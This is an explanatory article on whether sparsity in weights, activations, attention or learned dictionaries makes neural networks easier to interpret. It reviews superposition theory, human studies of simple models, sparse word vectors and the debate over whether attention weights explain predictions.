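# Does Sparsity by Itself Make Neural Computation Easier to Explain?

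## What do sparsity and explanation mean here?

A neural network computes with many numbers. It learns these numbers in training, so no programmer writes its rules. The network, or a description of it, is *sparse* when most of the numbers in some set are zero. Interpretability is the field that studies what networks learn and how they compute. Many researchers in the field expect sparsity to make networks easier to understand, because a calculation with a dozen working parts should be easier to follow than one with millions.

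The evidence is mixed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with nearly all their connections set to zero. The parts that carried out simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. By contrast, *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports that interpretability collapsed under extreme sparsity in models of synthetic images, with two different methods of enforcing the sparsity. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that ordinary networks are mostly legible without enforced sparsity. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because "sparse" and "explain" can each mean several things.

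### Four places for zeros

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its *activation*. A common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations vary with the input.

Current language models are mostly *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for each token's position. Two kinds of layer alternately update the hidden state. Attention layers move information between positions, so the hidden state at the word "bank" usually carries information about the rest of the sentence too. How much each position contributes is set by *attention weights*, which are numbers that sum to one. Despite their name, attention weights behave like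 activations, since the model computes them anew for every input. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) contain the neurons and process one position at a time.

Researchers can look for zeros, or force them, in four places. In a weight-sparse network, most connections are missing. In an activation-sparse network, all the connections may exist, but only a few neurons respond to any given input. In sparse attention, each position draws on only a few others. Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and build a sparse description of its activations. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds the first network's activations from a few of them. Most entries are then zero in the *code*, the list of how strongly each pattern contributes.

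Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of nonzero entries, and L1, the sum of the entries' absolute values. The list (3, 0, 0, −1, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4. The list (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has an L0 of 5 and an L1 of 2.5, so it looks sparser by L1 even though it has no zeros.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that L0 is the property people usually want but is awkward to train for. Training changes values in small steps, and moving the −1 to −0.9 lowers L1 by 0.1 but leaves L0 unchanged, so L0 can't be used to choose the direction of a step. Penalising L1 has a loophole. An autoencoder can shrink every entry of its code and lengthen the dictionary patterns to compensate, which lowers L1 without producing any zeros, so designers usually fix the length of the patterns. The alternative is to limit L0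 directly. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero.

A network can be sparse in one of these places and dense in another. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, compared with 1 in 4 activations, and the entries of the hidden state that runs through the layers are rarely exactly zero. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons and leaves the rest idle, but almost all its weights are nonzero. A sparse autoencoder's code can have only a handful of nonzero entries even when the hidden state it describes has no zeros.

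In a looser sense, a network is also sparse if most of its activations are not zero but can be removed with little effect on its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, deleted the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. But anyone trying to explain a network has to deal with the number of neurons that remain, not their share. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons various models need per token. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so the largest model is sparser but has about twenty times as many neurons to explain.

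### Why anyone expects sparsity to help

The main theoretical reason is *superposition*. Interpretability researchers think of a network as representing *features*, properties of the input such as "this text is in French". Ideally each neuron would be *monosemantic*, standing for one feature, but many are *polysemantic* and respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature as a direction across many neurons.

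*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the trick with colours. Suppose a network has two dimensions to record red, green and blue, and represents them as directions 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, reading along the red direction gives 1, and reading along green or blue gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the record is perfect. If red and green are both present, each reads 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel and all read 0. So the packing works well as long as the colours seldom appear together.

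Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training finds such packings on its own. They gave small networks five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. In *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. Storing features in directions that aren't exactly perpendicular causes interference, since each active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours.

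"Sparse" can also describe features that each appear rarely in the data. This rarity makes it worthwhile for a network to use the same neuron for several features. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a trained network may be a noisy, compressed simulation of a much larger, very sparse network. If so, the natural remedy is to remove the compression, either by training a network whose zeros leave little room to pack features together or by learning a sparse dictionary that recovers the features after training.

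Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Cammarata goes further and argues that the classic examples came from poor architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to an early image network, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

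The hardest case for the expectation comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy example in which four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token with certainty when A appears and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, so training favors it. This argument assumes cross-entropy loss, which language models use. Under squared error, which autoencoders use,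 the mixed neuron's advantage can disappear.

### Three ways for an explanation to succeed

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what actually produces the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which set out the distinction for language models, gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to write one for each of a model's decisions. Its explanations may be convincing but unrelated to how the model decided. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

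Experiments on sparsity measure three outcomes. One is whether people can predict or describe the model better. To score this, Barez and colleagues propose having people make predictions on inputs they have not seen, then subtracting the share they get right without the explanation from the share they get right with it. This is a harder test than asking whether an explanation seems clear, which measures only plausibility.

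Studies can also test, without human participants, whether a written description predicts when a unit is active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) had a language model read the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and describe them. The model then used only the description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated the neuron. Half of them did, and guessing would score 0.5.

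The remaining outcome is whether the explanation holds up under *ablation*, in which a researcher replaces a component's activity with zero or with its average and watches what changes. To test a *circuit*, a subset of units and connections said to carry out a task, researchers can ablate either the circuit or everything outside it. Korznikov and colleagues tested an 11-neuron circuit in a model that completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. When they set every neuron outside the circuit to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability, so the circuit was nearly sufficient. When they set only the 11 neurons to zero, the model kept 20%, so the circuit was largely but not wholly necessary.

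Success on one outcome does not guarantee success on the others. A circuit can pass an ablation test and still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent about a researcher-day on each of the circuits they read by hand. A description can also fit the inputs that activate a neuron but miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron that pushes a model towards the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the inputs that activate the neuron leaves out the name.

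### What "by itself" demands

Attributing a gain to sparsity requires a comparison with a dense model of equal performance. Sparsity usually lowers accuracy, and a weaker model may be simpler to describe just because it does less. Korznikov and colleagues make a good comparison. Their sparse model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, 8 of which can fire at a time. Its neurons' descriptions scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach that loss, so they also tested a dense model of equal width, which scored 0.667. Neither comparison holds everything fixed, but the sparse model scored much higher in both. The result comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories with one random seed.

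An experiment also needs a *null model*, a case with nothing learned to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A high score therefore means little without a random network's score for comparison. Guessing, which scores 0.5, is a weaker baseline because it doesn't account for structure in the text itself.

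Finally, the explanation has to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a rule for when each single weight matters. They switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, then switched it off only where the rule applied. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect, left at most 25% to the remaining positions, and covered no more than half the text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose rules passed on the text used to write them, on fresh text, and on a stricter test. The stricter test used ten fresh samples and also required a score reliably above a "not interpretable" baseline.

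| Model | Same text | Fresh text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the fairest pair to compare because they share an architecture, though that doesn't guarantee they perform equally well. The sparse model leads by a factor of 1.6 on the original text and by more than 6 on the strict test. Fresh inputs lowered every figure but strengthened the case for sparsity.

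Even with these controls, sparsity tends to come with other changes, most commonly added width. When Korznikov and colleagues widened the dense model from 1 to 32 times the size of the hidden state, its score rose from 0.565 to 0.667 with no sparsity imposed. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret.

A neuron that takes both positive and negative values can represent two things, one with each sign. Many sparse codes allow only non-negative values, so part of an apparent gain from sparsity may come from representing those two things separately. The dense models of Korznikov and colleagues keep the ReLU, which also prevents negative values, so sign separation cannot explain the gap they report.

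The labelling method can also change, with very large effects. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimate for a modern model is that roughly 90% of neuron "poles", counting each sign separately, have one main function. Nobody forced zeros into either model, but the models, the tools and the unit of counting all changed. A study that used better tools to label its sparse model than its dense one could record a large gain in the same way.

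## Do people understand a model better when it has fewer parts?

The usual argument for sparsity is that human memory is limited. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Rudin and colleagues apply this limit to models in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). A person can keep track of a model with a handful of inputs, spot a typing error in one of them, and work out how changing one input would change the prediction. Rudin and colleagues make this argument for tables of data in which each input means something, such as a person's age or income. They add that a sparser model is not always more interpretable.

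Miller's limit applies to items, and an item can be large or small. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine items to someone reading letter by letter but three to someone who recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether people can handle similar numbers of features and whole examples, since an example can hold much more information than a single feature. We can infer little about the burden on readers from the number of parts in a model until we know what they can treat as one part.

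In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton argues that interpretability depends partly on whether a model's parts make intuitive sense. Many people regard a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the standard example of an interpretable model. But it loses *simulatability* if it has too many inputs for a person to work through the whole calculation, and it loses *decomposability* if its inputs are so heavily processed that they and their weights no longer make intuitive sense. Engineers often have to process the inputs heavily for a linear model to match a deep network. A model with four inputs can therefore be easy to calculate and still explain very little if each input is an obscure formula.

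### Predicting, following and correcting a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used a model with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its predictions. A further group had no model.

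Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten typical apartments in the test, so neither performed better on those.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict. People who saw the two coefficients guessed most accurately. People who saw all eight were the least accurate, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen the two coefficients on earlier apartments made estimates closer to the model's prediction before they saw it. They had probably learned the formula, which was $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot plus a constant.

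People did not follow the model more closely when they understood its formula. On typical apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients made estimates no closer to the model's predictions than people who used the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. Following the model would have helped them, since it was more accurate on average than they were.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a more sensitive measure called *weight of advice*. If a person first estimates *u*₁, sees the model's prediction *m*, and then settles on *u*₂, the weight of advice is |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 scores 0.5. The simple, visible model again had no significant advantage.

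To test whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models overpriced it because they added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who saw only the prediction. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model.

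Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they gave 800 people the two-feature model and warned half of them that the apartment was unusual. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. Showing the coefficients caused the harm, even when there were only two. Using fewer features had no strong effect in either direction on how well people caught errors.

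*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested splitting up the advice itself and found a similar drawback. Participants who received separate AI advice for each type of data overrode wrong advice less often than those who received one combined recommendation. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, without measurably reducing how often they overrode wrong advice.

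### What slows people down

The apartment experiments compared only two sizes of model, while Lage and colleagues varied several kinds of complexity separately. They recruited 900 people and analysed responses from the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and didn't stall on a question. The system in the study recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a list of rules linking an alien's circumstances to suitable types of food or drug. Participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

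The table gives the estimated extra seconds that people needed to answer correctly.

| Added to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts had a clear effect in both settings, while the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. A new concept was a combination of conditions that several rules shared. Some explanations defined the combination once, on its own line, and then referred to it by name. Others wrote it out in full wherever it applied. People took about 8 seconds longer with the first style for meals and 13 seconds longer for medicines, although programmers usually prefer that style. An explanation with shorter rules can therefore take longer to use. Lage and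 colleagues suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think participants took longer on harder questions instead of making more mistakes, because they had been told to put accuracy first and speed second. Excluding people who failed the practice questions probably also removed many who would have made errors. In a study of 1,000 people, however, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*) found that participants made more mistakes as the number of operations needed to run the model rose, both when they predicted its output and when they worked out the effect of a small change to the input.

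Brevity is also not enough to make an explanation useful. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) proposes a "cognitive window" within which studying machine-learned rules helps people. Under this proposal, an explanation does harm if it involves more possibilities than working memory can manage. Even a manageable explanation brings no benefit unless applying it takes less mental effort than a solution that needs less background knowledge.

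The form of an explanation also matters, even when the number of inputs stays the same. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes each. They then gave 340 people approximate explanations of the networks in the form of weights, a decision tree of if-then rules, or a mixture of both. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear. People predicted the networks' answers less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but having to recall weights did not reduce accuracy. In every condition, finding a change that would reverse a network's answer was harder than predicting the answer.

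### A deep network with a sparse last layer

All these explanations were small enough to fit on a screen. A deep network is not, but researchers can make part of it sparse. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this with the last layer of image and text classifiers. This layer is a linear model whose inputs are the features that the rest of the network has learned. They left the rest of the network alone and refitted the last layer with a penalty on its weights *β*:

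λ[(1 − α)½‖*β*‖₂² + α‖*β*‖₁]

The first term penalises the squares of the weights, which discourages large ones, and the second, the L1 penalty, pushes weights to zero. λ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and α sets the balance between them. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the researchers could cut the features used per class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30. In their standard ImageNet network, accuracy fell from 74.0% with the dense layer to 72.2% with the sparse one.

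To test whether people understood the result, Wong and colleagues showed online workers pictures of five features that the layer used for some class, with their weights, but didn't name the class. The workers chose which of three photographs best matched it, and the answer counted as correct if the model also gave that photograph the highest score. Workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

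The gain is better explained by five features covering more of what a sparse layer does than by people having less to read, since both groups saw five features from the same underlying network. With only the ten most heavily weighted features of the standard ImageNet network, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.8% with the sparse layer and from 74.0% to 58.5% with the dense layer. In a text model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the top five features preserved all of the sparse layer's 90.4% accuracy but left the dense layer at 53.1%, close to chance. A short list of features from a dense layer can therefore misrepresent the model. Sparsity made short explanations more faithful, which made them more useful to people.

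The features still had to be recognisable. The pictures of features in the main paper come from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them and tend to have features that make more sense to people. Pictures of features from ordinary networks are often hard to make out. Making the last layer sparse also doesn't explain how the earlier layers compute the features.

The sparse layer helped the researchers find a flaw that the dense one obscured. They examined a toxic-comment classifier that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the words that best activated the features counting *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time and the original dense model's 62.2%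 of the time, so the sparse layer did not create the flaw.

This success is consistent with the apartment results because the researchers were looking for general patterns in the classifier, whereas the apartment participants had to notice one strange case while estimating prices. Wong and colleagues also tested whether workers could see why the sparse ImageNet model misclassified a photograph. In over 30% of errors, setting one feature to zero corrected the answer. Workers said this feature matched the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. This suggests the errors were understandable, but the test had no dense model for comparison, so it can't show that sparsity made them understandable.

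### Zeros, signs and word vectors

Studies of word vectors test more directly whether zeros make individual parts meaningful. A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Two widely used sets, GloVe and word2vec, give each word 300 numbers. Individual positions in the list, called dimensions, rarely have an obvious meaning.

Researchers measure this with a *word-intrusion test*. They take the four words that score highest on one dimension, add a word that scores low on it, and ask people to find the odd one out. If the dimension stands for something like "mountainous terrain", the intruder is easy to spot. With five words to choose from, random guessing is right 20% of the time.

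An early method called non-negative sparse embeddings (NNSE), which *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) describes, required the numbers in each word vector to be mostly zero and never negative. Results for NNSE alone can't show which requirement helped. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) offers a more informative comparison. Its method, also called SPINE, is a sparse autoencoder that turns each existing word vector into 1,000 non-negative numbers. The paper compares it with SPOWV, an older method from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), set to produce sparse, non-negative vectors of the same length. Three workers answered each question, and the table gives the percentage of intruders that the majority identified.

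| Word vectors | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 23.0 | 26.1 |
| SPOWV | 28.2 | 41.8 |
| SPINE | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The SPOWV vectors made from GloVe were sparse, had no negative values and had more than three times as many dimensions as the dense originals, but they scored only about five points higher. The SPINE vectors shared these properties and scored 40 points higher than SPOWV, so something else must account for most of SPINE's gain.

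The answer may depend partly on where the zeros fall. SPINE keeps each value *z* between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty of *z*(1 − *z*), which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. Suppose a dimension has an average value of 0.5 over four words. It could be 0.5 for all four, or 1 for two of them and 0 for the others. The penalty is lower for the second arrangement, in which the dimension separates members of a category from non-members.

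An ordinary L1 penalty has no such preference. It also doesn't distinguish between one dimension that is zero for every word and two that are each zero for half the words. When Subramanian and colleagues used L1 instead, the dimensions scored lower on an automatic measure of coherence at the same reconstruction error.

Differences in tuning may also explain some of the 40 points. The researchers chose SPINE's settings to maximise that same coherence measure, which tends to agree with human judgement. For SPOWV they used its developers' recommended settings, chosen for performance on a word-similarity task. SPINE also became less interpretable with 500 dimensions and more interpretable with 2,000 or more, though at that size it did much worse on practical language tasks.

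None of this evidence separates the effect of non-negativity from that of sparsity. The SPOWV paper says that earlier work often linked non-negativity with interpretability, but the SPINE study did not test sparse vectors that allow negative values. There is also some evidence that vectors don't need zeros to be interpretable. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* describes methods that rotate word vectors onto new axes, with reported gains in interpretability, but warns that the scores for these methods come from the vectors themselves and may not match people's judgments.

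In a later human test with French words, *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compared SPINE with a method that builds its dimensions from groups of closely connected words. People spotted the intruders about equally well with both methods. But word intrusion measures only whether a dimension's top words belong together, not how a network uses the dimension. Human ratings of neurons or sparse-dictionary entries can have the same weakness.

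### Few parts or familiar parts?

Having fewer parts has helped people most when they had to work through a model themselves, either to predict its output or to trace which features drove it. When people choose the explanation they like, brevity seems to matter little. Much of the evidence comes from *counterfactual explanations*, which tell someone what would have to change for a decision to go the other way. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that they would have got the loan with a higher income. Designers often prefer counterfactuals that change as few features as possible, and call this property sparsity.

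People don't seem to prefer counterfactual explanations with fewer changes. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), participants explained their choices between counterfactuals, and only 8 of 573 responses cited fewer changes. Many people preferred more changes because they made the explanation seem more detailed. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals on several qualities, and complexity appeared to be independent of satisfaction.

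One reason may be that some changes are harder to make than others. For someone who can't move house, one change of address may be worse than three small changes to a budget. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied 43 people and modelled their preferences by weighting each change by how hard that person would find it. The model predicted the preferred counterfactual about 84% of the time, clearly better than measuring only the size of the changes. These studies measure what people like, so they are evidence about plausibility more than about understanding.

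Familiar names can also help people understand a model. In *Word Equations* (2020), each dimension of a sparse word vector is labeled with an ordinary word, and people found intruders more accurately when they saw the label as a hint. The named concepts that slowed people down in the alien experiments were new combinations of conditions, which people had to look up before using them.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tested Lipton's concern about obscure inputs by comparing models that each used five features and differed only in which five. People first rated how understandable each feature was. One model then used the five most informative features, and the other used the five most understandable from a slightly longer list of informative ones. For predicting whether someone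 smokes, choosing the more understandable features replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine, with age and weight, and accuracy barely changed.

Sixty people compared explanations from the two models side by side and chose the one they understood better. They picked the more familiar features about 65% of the time for a telephone company's customer data and 72% for the smoking data. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and their ratings showed only small differences that were not statistically significant. Rossberg and colleagues give more weight to the side-by-side choices because that method is more sensitive and the rating scale had not been validated. But participants judged their own understanding, and the study did not test whether familiar features helped them predict the model's output.

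## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention weights seem to offer a short explanation made of familiar parts. Software can shade each word of a text by the weight the model gave it, and often only a few words are dark. Ordinary attention only looks sparse here, because the usual formula, softmax, gives every word a positive weight, however small. In 2019 several research groups tested whether the dark words are the ones that produce the prediction.

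The tests mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and compute a hidden state *h*ₜ, a running summary of the text, at each word *t*. An attention layer assigns each hidden state a weight *α*ₜ and adds up the products, *c* = Σ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ, and a final layer turns *c* into a prediction. Each weight therefore applies to a hidden state, which also contains information from other words, and not to the word itself.

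### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They compared the weights with two such measures. *Gradient importance* is how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change slightly. *Leave-one-out importance* is how much the output changes when a researcher deletes the word and runs the model again.

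For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by each measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on roughly two-thirds of pairs.

The table gives average correlations with attention. Where an entry is a range, it covers the two classes in that task. The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention combines them.

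| Task | Gradient, recurrent | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, word by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anemia, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

On average, τ was more than 0.2 higher between gradient and leave-one-out importance than between attention and leave-one-out. Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their near-random ranking could lower τ, but this noise should affect both comparisons. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention agrees less because the hidden states mix information from different words. They also warn that neither gradient nor leave-one-out importance is a ground truth.

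Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights affect the output by keeping the hidden states fixed and shuffling the weights 100 times for each text. The output often barely changed, even when one word had started with a large weight. They then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original attention was heavily on "waste". An adversarial version put it on "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

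Hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights did change the output for these notes, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also thought that attention might be more transparent if it were restricted to a few words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues later tested this idea in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021).

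### Erasing what the model attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether it ranks the hidden states correctly, not how those states relate to words. They set a state's weight to zero, scaled up the others so they again summed to one, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, *c* would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

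In models that attend to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the most attention usually shifted the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84–90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's answer. This may be partly because the documents are redundant. For example, any of several sentences can show that a question is about sport.

Serrano and Smith therefore erased states one after another, from the top of the attention ranking down, until the answer changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by gradient, which here is how fast the model's confidence in its answer changes with each attention weight. In every model whose hidden states mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking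 did. Some models that attended to individual words, often hundreds of them, kept their answer until most of the weights were erased.

Answers changed sooner when each hidden state mixed in only nearby words, and much sooner when it drew on a single word. Without mixing, attention ranked the states about as well as the gradient did, or better, which agrees with the last column of Jain and Wallace's results. Attention seems to be a fair guide to important words when each weight corresponds to one word, but the models without mixing were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

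### Do altered weights offer a rival explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to their shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them all.

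This freedom makes alternative weights easy to find. An average IMDb review in these experiments has 179 words, and the classifier reduces their weighted states to a single number, so many sets of weights will give nearly the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention might provide an explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. When every word had equal weight, the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. It fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey and baseball posts. If a model hardly needs attention, finding that altered weights barely change its predictions reveals little, so they dropped the news and sports tasks. This removed the classification task with the weakest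 correlations in Jain and Wallace's study.

They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. Attention varied a lot on notes for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights there less surprising. The weights were quite stable on SST, a set of short sentences from film reviews.

In one diagnostic test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights supplied from outside the network. If a recurrent network's attention weights improve this simpler network's predictions, they must carry some information about which words matter. The table gives F1 scores.

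| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their replacement for Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. They trained a complete second model, *a*, to imitate the predictions of the original model, *b*, on every text while attending differently. Training minimised

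TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*ᵦ) − λ KL(*α*ₐ ‖ *α*ᵦ)

The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, and the second rewards distance between their attention weights. A larger λ makes that reward stronger.

For each of the four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a rival model whose attention was far from the original model's but whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the original's. But on most tasks, a given change in attention made the predictions differ more from the original's than it had when Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text. The simple network also performed poorly when it used the rival models' attention weights, except on anemia.

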